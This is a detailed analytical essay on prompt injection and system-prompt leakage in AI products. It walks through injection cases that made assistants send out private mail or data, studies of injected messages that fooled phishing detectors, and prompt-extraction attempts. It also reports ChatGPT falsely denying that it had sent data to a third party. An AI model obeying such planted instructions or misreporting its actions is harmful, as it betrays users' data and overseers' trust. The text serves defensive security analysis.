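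CaMeL belongs to a wider family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The strictest design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. The paper discusses the loss of flexibility through case studies, including an email assistant, but does not measure it on a benchmark.

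Marking untrusted text is a much weaker kind of separation. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping external mail in tags and telling the model to treat the contents as information only. This takes little effort and may help, but more than half of the teams that tried to beat spotlighting, which works in much the same way, at the fourth level of the contest succeeded.

### Limiting the data in each call

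A product can also limit the data that a successful injection can reach. The mail sorter could summarise each email in a separate call and have ordinary code list the results on one page. A hostile message could still falsify its own summary, but the model would have no other mail to copy from. Summarising 40 emails would then take 40 calls instead of one, each including the 400-word prompt. The customer would also lose any summary that connects several messages, such as a note that three people are waiting for the same contract.

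PromptArmor's tests of two other products from Superhuman's owner show that the risk depends on what data an assistant can read. An attacker could make both products load a hostile image, but Grammarly's assistant appeared to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it seldom had private data and a stranger's text in the same context. Superhuman Go could read web pages and search connected services at the same time. When a tester asked it about a page of customer reviews, instructions planted on the page made it send out financial figures from an email in the tester's Gmail.

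Vendors can keep strangers' mail out of some tasks. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. This restriction may be reasonable for a company that mostly asks Copilot about internal projects, but it would defeat the purpose of the mail sorter, whose customers mostly want to know what outsiders have written.

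### Blocking outbound requests

Outbound controls work even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions and has private mail in its context, and some are very simple. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. The mail sorter could likewise show its summaries as plain text, though this would lose some formatting and convenience.

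Lists of permitted destinations are harder to get right. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service, and in the Superhuman attack it left through a Google one. Both services were permitted because the vendors trusted the companies that owned them. A trusted owner doesn't guarantee that no outsider can use the service to receive data, so a vendor has to check each permitted address for features that forward requests or store what they contain.

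Products may also have outbound channels that their developers overlooked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which was not supposed to reach the public internet. The environment could still make DNS queries, which turn a domain name into a numerical address, and these queries carried data out. In a test with a patient's laboratory results, ChatGPT falsely said it had not sent anything to a third party, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and it is unknown whether anyone had exploited it.

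Another option is to ask the user to approve each request, and OpenAI offers such a setting for connected apps. It helps if the user can see exactly what data will be sent and where. But a user who has to approve dozens of harmless lookups a day will probably stop reading the requests.

A better solution for the mail sorter is to have ordinary code make the lookup request instead of the model. The code can find every domain in an incoming email, look them all up and give the model the ratings along with the message. It should look up all of them because, if the model chose one of 64 domains in a hostile email, its choice could still reveal 6 bits. With this change, the sorting call needs no tools and the summary call no longer needs its lookup tool.

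## Whether a leaked system prompt counts as a vulnerability

The email assistants EmailGPT and The Librarian have both leaked their system prompts. EmailGPT's leak has a number in CVE, the international catalogue of publicly known security flaws, and some databases rate it critical. The Librarian's leaks have no CVE numbers, although other flaws in the product do, and its maker does not think it has to keep the prompt secret.

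### EmailGPT

EmailGPT is a Chrome extension and online service that uses OpenAI's models to help people write email in Gmail. In *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, Alshehri (2024) reported that a user could take over the service by direct prompt injection and make it reveal its hard-coded prompts or carry out unwanted ones. Alshehri, who worked at a security research centre owned by Synopsys and later by Black Duck, warned of intellectual property leakage, denial of service and financial loss, since EmailGPT's operator pays for every request an attacker sends to the model.

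The centre contacted the developers three times between 26 February and 1 May 2024 and got no answer. In early June it published the advisory, which recommended removing EmailGPT from networks immediately. In Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in EmailGPT Discovered*, Alshehri played down the flaw, noting that few people use the software, but warned that exposing the prompts and users' email would be a "total loss of confidentiality". The warning about email is speculative. According to the same article, some email content could leak depending on how the AI provider handles the model's "memory", but Alshehri reported no case of one user reading another's mail.

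The prompt also may not have been confidential. The advisory links to a public GitHub repository and lists its "main" branch as the affected software. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), the official record of the flaw, likewise identifies the affected versions by a commit, which is a saved state of the code. EmailGPT's prompt was hard-coded, so anyone could probably have read it on GitHub without attacking the service. The developers may have run the service with a different, private prompt, but Alshehri doesn't compare the leaked text with the published code. If they match, the extraction revealed nothing new, and the only remaining problem is that strangers could run their own requests at the operator's expense.

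### The Librarian

The Librarian manages its users' email, calendars and documents and can connect to Gmail and Google Drive. In October 2025, the security company Mindgard tested it for two days, extracted system prompts in two ways and found several routes into the vendor's internal cloud network. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists the prompt extractions together with the network routes in *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026).

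The two prompt leaks, one through an image and one through a document, have CERT/CC reference numbers but no CVE numbers. The four flaws with CVE numbers all involve a tool for fetching web pages, which could also reach machines inside the company's network. An outsider could use it to scan that network, see which programs were running, and retrieve the login page of a database administration tool. CERT/CC attributes the most serious risks, such as credential theft and control of the company's systems, largely to these four flaws. It says the prompt leaks could lead to jailbreaks or unintended actions by the AI.

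The company moved web fetching to an outside service and told CERT/CC that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model". This describes what the company commits to protecting, but an attacker may still find the prompt useful.

Mindgard thinks a leaked system prompt counts as a vulnerability. In *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue*, it disagrees with OWASP's guidance and argues that a system prompt is sensitive because the prompt shows how a product works and hints at what its tools are allowed to do. But Mindgard also writes that its methods for extracting the prompt "are not vulnerabilities unto themselves".

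Mindgard's own account only modestly supports the claim that the prompt matters. The assistant listed its tools when the testers asked, including the web-fetching tool that all four CVE numbers relate to, so they may not have needed the prompt to find the worst flaws. However, the prompt revealed hidden tags that the assistant recognises in users' messages. Mindgard suspected that an attacker could misuse these tags but did not investigate them extensively.

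The prompt also stated that the tester had a paid subscription. Mindgard advises defining and enforcing such privileges in code. If users could unlock paid features by persuading the model that they had a subscription, hiding the sentence would not fix the problem, because they could guess it.

### One flaw with scores from 6.5 to 9.1

Security teams often decide which flaws to fix first by their score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Alshehri's team gave EmailGPT's flaw 6.5, or medium. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gave it 9.1, or critical. Both used version 3.1 of the system, which calculates a score as follows when a flaw's effects stay within the vulnerable component:

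ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

The score can't exceed 10, and it is 0 if the impact is 0. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. AV, the attack vector, is 0.85 if the attacker can work from anywhere on the internet and 0.62 if they must share a network with the target, which CVSS calls adjacent access. The last three factors cover the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a victim has to do something. Both raters chose the values for the easiest attack, which are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 respectively.

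NVD's settings, which Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) reproduces, differ from the discoverer's in two places:

| | Discoverer | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent (0.62) | Network (0.85) |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | None (0) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | High (0.56) |
| Impact | 3.60 | 5.18 |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 3.89 |
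| Base score | 6.5 | 9.1 |

Changing the attack vector alone would raise the discoverer's score to 7.5, and the loss of availability adds the other 1.6 points. NVD is probably right about the vector, because EmailGPT is an online service and Alshehri himself wrote that anyone with access to it could exploit the flaw.

Availability is harder to judge. Alshehri's advisory mentions denial of service, but he left it out of his score. An attacker might stop the service by using up the operator's budget for model calls, which would justify NVD's setting, but neither rater published evidence of this. Such an attack would be unrelated to leaking the prompt.

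Both raters score the loss of confidentiality as high, which is the most doubtful part of their ratings. Under the CVSS standard, a loss is high if the attacker gets all the information in the affected component, or a smaller amount that does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password. A loss is low if the attacker gets some restricted information but the harm is limited. Leaking the mail sorter's prompt would be a high loss because the prompt contains an API key. Leaking a private prompt that only tells a model how to write polite emails would be a low loss at most, and leaking a prompt already on GitHub would be no loss.

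The formula gives these scores for the three possibilities:

| Loss of confidentiality | Discoverer's other settings | Network access, no loss of availability | NVD's other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Low | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

NVD's score would still be 7.5 if the prompt were worthless, so its "critical" rating is poor evidence that leaking a prompt is dangerous. The discoverer's score would fall to zero in that case because it depends entirely on confidentiality.

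CVSS also doesn't distinguish between kinds of information once a rater rates the loss as high. Tenable's *CVE-2026-0616* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 to the flaw that exposed The Librarian's database login page. The settings are the same as those in the top row of the middle column, so a leaked prompt and a possible way into a company's database can receive the same score. NVD's score for EmailGPT is higher than both.

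CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a different scheme. The day after the advisory came out, it recorded no known exploitation of the EmailGPT flaw, judged that attackers could not easily automate exploitation, and classed the flaw's technical impact as "partial". The only other option is "total", which means the attacker gains complete control of the software or all its information. The "partial" rating fits a low confidentiality loss better than a high one.

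The flaw has several published severity scores. yack.one's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), a copy of the vulnerability database, shows the score changing from 6.5 to 9.1 on 18 June 2024 and back to 6.5 on 21 November. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 9.1. The discoverer's team gave the flaw another score, 8.5, under CVSS 4.0. For that score, the team assumed that the attacker needs some privileges and that the attack could seriously harm other systems, neither of which it assumed for its CVSS 3.1 score.

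### The argument that a prompt is not a secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. According to OWASP, the danger comes from what developers store in the prompt or rely on the model to enforce.

In OWASP's example, a bank chatbot's system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that a customer who learns the limit may be able to get around it. But knowing the limit helps the customer only if the model enforces it. If the bank's ordinary software rejects any transfer over the limit, the customer gains nothing from reading the prompt. If only the model checks, hiding the prompt doesn't make the bank safe, because a customer might persuade the model to allow a larger transfer without ever having seen the prompt.

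Security engineers reasoned this way long before language models. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system". A cipher's method will probably leak because many people have to know it, and an army cannot easily replace it. But few people need the key, which is short, and the army can change it within hours.

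Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy captures the machine, as long as the key stays secret. The mail sorter's prompt is like the machine, because any paying customer can try to extract it and a rewritten version could leak in the same way. The API key is like the cipher key, so the principle supports keeping it out of the prompt.

The comparison with a cipher is weaker for the sorting rules. A good cipher protects a message even from someone who knows everything about the cipher except the key, but a phishing filter has no key. A fraudster who knows what the mail sorter checks for has a better chance of writing a message that passes. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the company should therefore expect the rules to leak and avoid relying on their secrecy. The principle doesn't require the company to publish them, though, and keeping them private may slow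 some fraudsters down.

Customers can work out some of the rules, such as the three-day deadline, by sending ordinary test emails, so even perfect protection of the prompt's text would not keep every rule secret. A vendor that promised to keep its rules secret would also have to stop customers from learning them by using the product.

### What bug bounties pay for

Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and the rules of these bug bounty programmes show which leaks they treat as flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, offers between $100 and $30,000. Under its rules, last revised in October 2026, attempts to leak the system prompt typically earn nothing, and neither do leaked server names or prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft reviews reports case by case and pays up to $12,000 for information disclosure,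 so a leak that exposed something more serious might still qualify.

Google (2023) explicitly made the same distinction, accepting reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. Under that rule, the mail sorter's prompt would qualify because it contains the API key. Once the developer removed the key, the prompt would qualify only if Google considered the exempt-sender list sensitive. Google later set up a separate programme for AI flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks as such but pays up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data and up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's summary does not mention system prompts.

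The rules of OpenAI's security bounty, published on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, exclude the content of prompts and responses unless there is a further security impact that the company can verify directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second programme for safety problems that don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. It covers injections that make a victim's AI agent leak sensitive data, provided the attack works at least half the time. A malicious email that rarely worked would not qualify, even though an attacker could send it to thousands of people.

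The safety programme also covers flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. The announcement doesn't mention system prompts, so it's unclear whether one of OpenAI's own unpublished prompts would count. A prompt that belongs to the mail sorter's developer isn't OpenAI's information.

These rules are limited evidence that companies consider prompt leaks harmless, since a company may also decline to pay for leaks because it can't fix them. OpenAI explains that safety problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for a bounty because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Prompt leaks are also so common that a company that paid for each one would spend a lot of money on reports of the same problem.

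CVE numbers have a similar limitation, because the same leak could get a number in one product and not in another. The CVE programme lets approved organisations assign the numbers. Synopsys, the discoverer's employer, assigned EmailGPT's. OpenAI assigns numbers for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour.

### Developers that publish their prompts

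Some developers publish their system prompts voluntarily. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI put its Grok chatbot's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after someone changed the prompt without authorisation and Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated answers. Publication lets outsiders look for such changes. It also shows that a major chatbot can operate when anyone, including attackers, can read its instructions.

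Even these companies have not always published their full prompts. Willison noted in his commentary on the Claude 4 prompt that Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he had to take from a leaked copy. Those descriptions tell the model how and when to search the web, for example, and are among the parts an attacker would most like to see.

Anthropic and xAI also risk less by publishing their prompts than the mail sorter's company would. They sell access to models that are very expensive to train, and nobody can reproduce Claude from its system prompt. The mail sorter runs on a model that any competitor can rent, so a copy of its prompt would reproduce most of the product. A published chatbot prompt also rarely contains a list of senders whose mail skips a security check. The published prompts are good evidence that a product can be safe without keeping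 its prompt secret, but they don't show that every company could publish its prompt without harm.

### Reasons to count a leak as a flaw

Some vendors treat prompt leaks as vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they found to all six platforms in their survey. Alibaba and Baidu classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four acknowledged the reports without giving a formal rating.

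The difference may be partly because the surveyed platforms run applications that outside developers wrote. A leak from an application on Alibaba's or Baidu's platform exposes a customer's prompt, while a Copilot leak exposes Microsoft's own text. That customer may have chosen the platform partly because users aren't supposed to see the prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's GPT Store also hosts other people's prompts and OpenAI did not rate the leaks.

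The ratings also don't show how Alibaba and Baidu would treat a leak of instructions alone. Yang and colleagues reported all their confirmed cases, and the survey as a whole included private documents, home addresses and API keys. A vendor could reasonably rate such a batch medium because of its worst cases.

Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property because each leaked prompt contained enough of the task's logic for an attacker to reconstruct or clone the application. This does not establish whether a court would protect the text as a trade secret.

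They also argue that a leak can help attackers carry out a worse attack. Their example is Windsurf, an AI coding tool, where attackers could use the logic in the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected URL-reading tool and steal sensitive configuration files. The serious damage in The Librarian also came through a tool that had too much access. In both cases, the company would have had to fix the tool even if the prompt had stayed private. Knowing the prompt may still save an attacker time, but it is unclear how much, because neither case compares attackers who had the prompt with attackers who didn't.

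Yang and colleagues cite EmailGPT as another example, in which crafted prompts bypassed controls and led to data disclosure. Their claim goes further than Alshehri's evidence, which doesn't show any private data leaving the service.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, also has an entry for extracting a model's system prompt, which it describes as potentially valuable intellectual property. The US standards institute NIST lists prompt extraction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defines it to include other hidden information in the context. These entries show that attackers try to obtain system prompts, but a product that reveals its prompt can still be working as its maker intended.

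### OWASP's new category

Both sides of the dispute cite OWASP. Yang and colleagues point out that OWASP lists system prompt leakage among the top ten risks for LLM applications, while vendors can quote the same entry's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret. OWASP's position is consistent if the entry is meant to warn developers about what they put in prompts, but its title suggests that the leak itself is the risk.

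OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition in August with a new ranking that it says draws on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the old seventh entry is now number eight, under the new title Hidden Context Exposure, and covers any hidden material the model works from. For the mail sorter, this would include the developer's 400 words, the tool description and the text that the model's provider adds.

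SecureFlag, a security training company, says that under the new category, exposure becomes relevant to security when the hidden text contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that "materially increase attacker capability". It also advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context.

This is clearer than the old title because it focuses on the consequences of a leak. But almost every system prompt contains some policy logic, so whether a leak counts as a vulnerability depends largely on the word "materially". A developer can easily apply that word to an API key. It is less obvious whether a fraudster becomes materially more capable by learning that the mail sorter treats a deadline within three days as urgent, since they could have found that out by sending five emails.

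### A security boundary and something of value

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a system prompt is not behind a security boundary with the claim that it has no value. A security boundary is a separation that a product promises to enforce, so crossing it counts as a vulnerability.

The company behind the mail sorter promises that one customer can't read another's mail. If someone breaks that separation, the product has a vulnerability, even if they find only old newsletters. A competitor who extracts the sorting rules may save months of work, but the company never promised to keep them hidden.

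This distinction almost completely resolves the dispute over The Librarian. Its maker said the prompt was not a boundary, and Mindgard said the prompt was useful to attackers but extracting it was not a vulnerability in itself, and both can be right. The distinction also reconciles the bounty rules with the researchers' view of prompts as intellectual property, because a company can decline to pay bounties for leaks that it still wants to prevent for commercial reasons.

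The ratings from Alibaba and Baidu are harder to reconcile with the bounty rules, because an agent platform and the developers who use it may have different expectations. A developer's instruction to keep the prompt private does not oblige the platform to protect it, but if the platform told developers that users could not see their prompts, the leak broke that promise.

A company also can't settle the matter just by writing a convenient threat model. The mail sorter's company could declare its prompt public and leave the API key in it, but a thief could still use the key. A better test is whether publishing the prompt would let anyone do something the product promises to prevent. By this test, exposing the key is harmful, unlike exposing the deadline rule.

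The list of exempt senders is a difficult case. Suppose a fraudster learns from the leaked list that mail from the payroll provider skips the phishing check. The fraudster then sends a message from a forged payroll address. If the mail sorter verifies the sender before applying the exemption, the forgery fails and the leaked list is of little use. If it doesn't, the forged message reaches the customer with the label "normal".

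Under OWASP's approach, the flaw is the missing verification, which the company should certainly fix first. But until the list leaked, the fraudster would have had to guess which of thousands of possible senders to imitate, and that made the customer safer. Separating boundaries from value doesn't settle whether a leak that removes this accidental protection is itself a vulnerability or only exposes an existing one.

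## What a product loses when its instructions are known

If the mail sorter's prompt appeared on a public forum, someone could run up bills with its API key, fraudsters could study its rules, and a competitor could copy them. Some of these losses have happened to products in use, researchers have demonstrated others in tests, and some are so far only theoretical.

### Keys, tools and embarrassment

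The clearest loss is a usable credential. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6 percent of the prompts leaked from live products, but they did not document any thefts.

A thief with the mail sorter's key could look up domains at the company's expense, or use up its quota so that genuine lookups fail. The key is hard-coded, so cancelling it before releasing a new version of the product would make every customer's lookups fail.

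A leaked prompt can also reveal the product's tools and permissions. An outside sender who read the mail sorter's prompt would learn that the model can request a lookup of any domain, which could carry data out of the customer's account. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through overly powerful tools in The Librarian and Windsurf, but it is unclear how much the prompt contributed.

Leaked instructions have already embarrassed one company: Microsoft had to confirm that Sydney's were genuine. How much a leak embarrasses a company depends on what the developer wrote. A leak from the mail sorter would show its customers that mail from certain companies skips the phishing check. The developer would find this awkward to explain if one of those companies were also an investor.

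### How the rules could help a phishing email pass

The list of exempt senders is probably the most useful part of the prompt for a fraudster. Even if the mail sorter verifies senders and stops forged addresses, the list shows which companies' accounts are worth breaking into, because a message from the payroll provider's real account passes verification and skips the phishing check. An exempt sender might also be a service anyone can use, such as an invoicing site that emails whatever its users write.

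Knowing the phishing criteria helps a fraudster avoid detection. Suppose the prompt tells the model to label a message phishing if it shows at least two of three signs: it asks for a password, threatens to close an account, or links to a domain registered in the past 30 days. A fraudster who knows this can drop the threat and wait a month before using the domain. The fraud still depends on asking for a password, but the message now shows only one sign. Secrecy therefore matters most for criteria that a fraudster can easily avoid. The model may still flag the message, since it also learned about phishing during training.

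The value of the leak also depends on whether the fraudster can test messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that knowing the rules raises a message's chance of passing from 5 percent to 25 percent. The expected number of attempts needed to get one through, 1/p, then falls from 20 to 4. A fraudster with a subscription can make all 20 attempts in their own mailbox, so the leak might save them an afternoon. A fraudster without one can't see the labels, and each failed attempt uses up a potential victim and may alert the company. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages, so this loss is plausible but untested.

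### Injected instructions on phishing websites

Two studies measured how well LLM-based phishing detectors resist injected instructions, but neither measured how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. For *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built 2,000 fake login pages by combining ten well-known brands, 25 injected messages and eight places to put a message, such as the page's metadata, hidden text or a small image. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address, and had to decide whether the site was phishing. Without an injected message, every model classified all the basic pages correctly.

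An attack counted as successful if the model gave any answer other than "phishing". This includes refusals and answers in a broken format, because they also stop an automated detector from working. The success rates were:

| Detector | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
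| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

The most effective messages described the page as having an innocent purpose, such as research or security training. With the short prompt, they succeeded 58.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3 percent against Grok 4 Fast. Other messages gave the model a new role or a long, pointless task, provoked a refusal, or corrupted the answer's format. Messages placed only in the web address worked less often, at most 33.5 percent of the time.

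InjectDefuser, the researchers' own defence, encloses the page between markers that contain an unpredictable identifier and instructs the model to treat everything between them as evidence, not instructions. It can also give the model a list of the brand's genuine domains, and ordinary code checks the format of the answer. The identifier is particularly useful if the prompt template leaks, because an attacker who has read the template still can't forge the closing marker without guessing the identifier.

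InjectDefuser protected GPT-5 less well on real phishing sites than on synthetic pages, but this was not true of the other models. Koide and colleagues added injected messages to copies of 25 real phishing sites, making 225 test pages. With the defence, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.9 percent of the time, about thirty times the rate on the synthetic pages. The rate for Grok 4 Fast barely changed, and the rates for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 fell to 48.0 and 20.4 percent. However, the defence made Gemma 3 flag far too many legitimate sites, 25.2 percent of 250, up from 6.5 percent with the short prompt. GPT-5's rate of false flags stayed close to 1 percent.

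The researchers searched existing phishing sites for prompt injections aimed at LLM detectors and found no clear examples. Barracuda has since reported some in phishing emails.

### Injected instructions in phishing emails

Injection was much less effective in Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in polished business language, which left 189 usable emails. They then added each of six injected instructions to each email, which gave 1,134 test cases. In a separate test, they added one instruction to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording. The table shows how many got past each model:

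| Emails | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, nothing injected | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Rewritten, with an injected instruction | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Original wording, with an injected instruction | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, adding an instruction to a rewritten email made it less likely to pass. The instructions bluntly stated that the email was safe, so the models may well have treated them as a sign of fraud. Grok-3's 12.3 percent is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how many of the 1,000 emails would have passed with nothing added. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10 to 40 percent, but all its injection results except Grok-3's 12.3 percent are below 5 percent.

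The two studies' results differ partly because Hasan and colleagues excluded any answer without a clear label, whereas the website study counted them as successful attacks. The website messages also included believable cover stories, which the email instructions mostly lacked. Hasan and colleagues tested no defence, and none of the models in either study is a current flagship.

### The missing comparison

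Neither study varied how much the attacker knew about the detector's prompt, and the attackers in both already knew something about it. All six email instructions use the exact label that the prompt asks for. In the website study, one sample message names a field in the detector's output, which an outsider would normally learn only from the prompt or a leaked answer. The success rates therefore don't show how well an attacker would do with no knowledge of the prompt, or how much better one would do with the full prompt.

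The test with rewritten emails comes closest to showing whether knowing the rules helps an attacker. The detailed prompt in the email study lists five warning signs, including poor grammar and an unprofessional structure. The rewriting removed only those two, and that alone got one in eight emails past Claude. But a fraudster could guess that bad grammar looks suspicious without seeing the prompt.

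A vendor could measure how much a leaked prompt helps attackers by comparing two groups of testers. Both groups would get the same classifier and the same number of attempts to fool it, but one would see the real prompt and the other a plausible but generic one. The difference in their success rates would measure the advantage from the leak. A third group, with no prompt but unlimited test messages, would show how much of that advantage a paying customer could get without the leak. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

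### How much of a product is in its prompt

Yang and colleagues argue that a leaked prompt is enough to clone an application. How good the clone is depends on how much of the product's quality comes from the prompt. Write S(m, p, d) for the quality of a product with model m, prompt p and data d, where d includes its connections to other services. A rival that replaces its own prompt p₁ with a stolen prompt p₂ gains

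S(m₁, p₂, d₁) − S(m₁, p₁, d₁)

where m₁ and d₁ are the rival's own model and data. If the owner uses the same rented model and has no special data, the stolen prompt makes the rival's product as good as the original. This is the position of many applications in the GPT Store, and to a large extent of the mail sorter. Otherwise the gain may be small, particularly if the rival's own prompt was already good.

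The two phishing studies give some idea of how much a prompt contributes. In the website study, the short and detailed prompts did equally well on the basic pages without an attack. Under attack, the detailed prompt cut GPT-5's failures by three quarters but increased Grok 4 Fast's, so a stolen prompt may even worsen results on a different model. Hasan and colleagues tested a minimal prompt and a longer one that lists warning signs on 180 safe and 20 phishing emails. They scored both on F1, which combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Across the three models, the minimal prompt averaged 0.793 and the longer one 0.657.

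That comparison needs caution because the test set is small and some of the published figures can't come from a single pass over it. For example, 97.5 percent of 20 emails is 19.5 emails. Both studies also used generic prompts, while the mail sorter's prompt contains exceptions that its developer learned from customers' complaints. A rival could write the generic part in an hour, but would need time and customers to discover the exceptions.

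A lawsuit over an allegedly stolen prompt shows how hard it is to separate the prompt's value from that of the rest of the product. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, called its system prompt a "crown jewel" in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025). The complaint also credits the product's success to a model trained specifically for medicine, a constant supply of new research, and partnerships with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, none of which a rival would get from the prompt alone.

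Many of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues recovered from real GPTs seemed likely to behave like the originals, which at least partly demonstrates that simple applications can be copied once their prompts are extracted. The claim that a company has lost customers because its prompt was copied is so far only an allegation.

### Testing whether a rival uses the same prompt

A company that suspects copying usually can't see the rival's prompt, but it can compare the two products' answers. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) call this prompt membership inference. Their method, Prompt Detective, sends the same questions to the suspect service and to a model running the company's own prompt. It converts the answers into numerical vectors and measures the distance between the two groups' averages.

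Some distance is normal, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The method shuffles the answers between the groups many times and measures the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is greater than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts probably differ. If it is similar to most of the shuffled ones, the test has found no difference, which is what the owner would expect if the rival had copied the prompt.

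A test with too few answers can miss a real difference between two prompts, which makes it harder for an owner to prove copying. Levin and colleagues found that minor changes to a prompt produce detectably different answers. With enough answers, an accidental match is unlikely, but a thief who slightly edits the stolen prompt may escape detection. The owner also has to know or guess which model the rival uses. For the mail sorter, the labels alone would be weak evidence, since two competent phishing filters will agree on most messages whatever their prompts.

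Watermarking gives the owner positive evidence of copying by planting a hidden signal in the prompt before anyone steals it. *PromptCARE* (2023) proposed a watermark that responds to a secret key in a query. The key has to be short and fit naturally into the sentence so that the thief's service doesn't filter it out. The watermark should also survive if the thief replaces words with synonyms. *PromptCOS* (2025) needs only the text of the answers. It optimises the prompt, a verification query and an expected signal together. The owner then sends the query to the suspect service and compares the answer with the signal, character by character, to find the most similar passage. A similarity above a set threshold counts as evidence of copying.

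These methods work best when a prompt is copied word for word. A thief who infers the mail sorter's rules from its labels and writes a new prompt gets much of the company's knowledge without copying the watermark. Both methods also need enough output to carry their signal, and a rival product that returns only one of four labels provides very little.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. According to the complaint, Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with the identification number of a real health professional in Florida. In November 2024 he allegedly tried dozens of times to get the chatbot's instructions, sometimes by disguising his requests as medical questions. But OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained any of the instructions, meaning that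 it believed this but couldn't yet show it.

In Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its lawyers denied that the company had obtained anything, writing that the chatbot's answers were all versions of a statement that the question was outside its scope. They argued that the law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret, not attempting to do so. They also objected that OpenEvidence had never said, even under seal, what in its prompt was secret, and pointed out that Anthropic publishes its prompts.

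Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The measures OpenEvidence listed were encrypting its code, prohibiting extraction in its terms of use, training the model to resist it, having staff sign confidentiality agreements, and showing the prompt to only a handful of employees.

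Proper means include reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. Troutman (2025), a law firm's commentary, cites a court decision that breaking a product's terms of use does not make reverse engineering improper. According to the commentary, the likely question is whether the "improper" prompts were themselves an improper means. The Act also lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so the false registration might have mattered more than the wording of the requests. Pathway Medical answered that anyone could have entered the same requests on the public site without an account.

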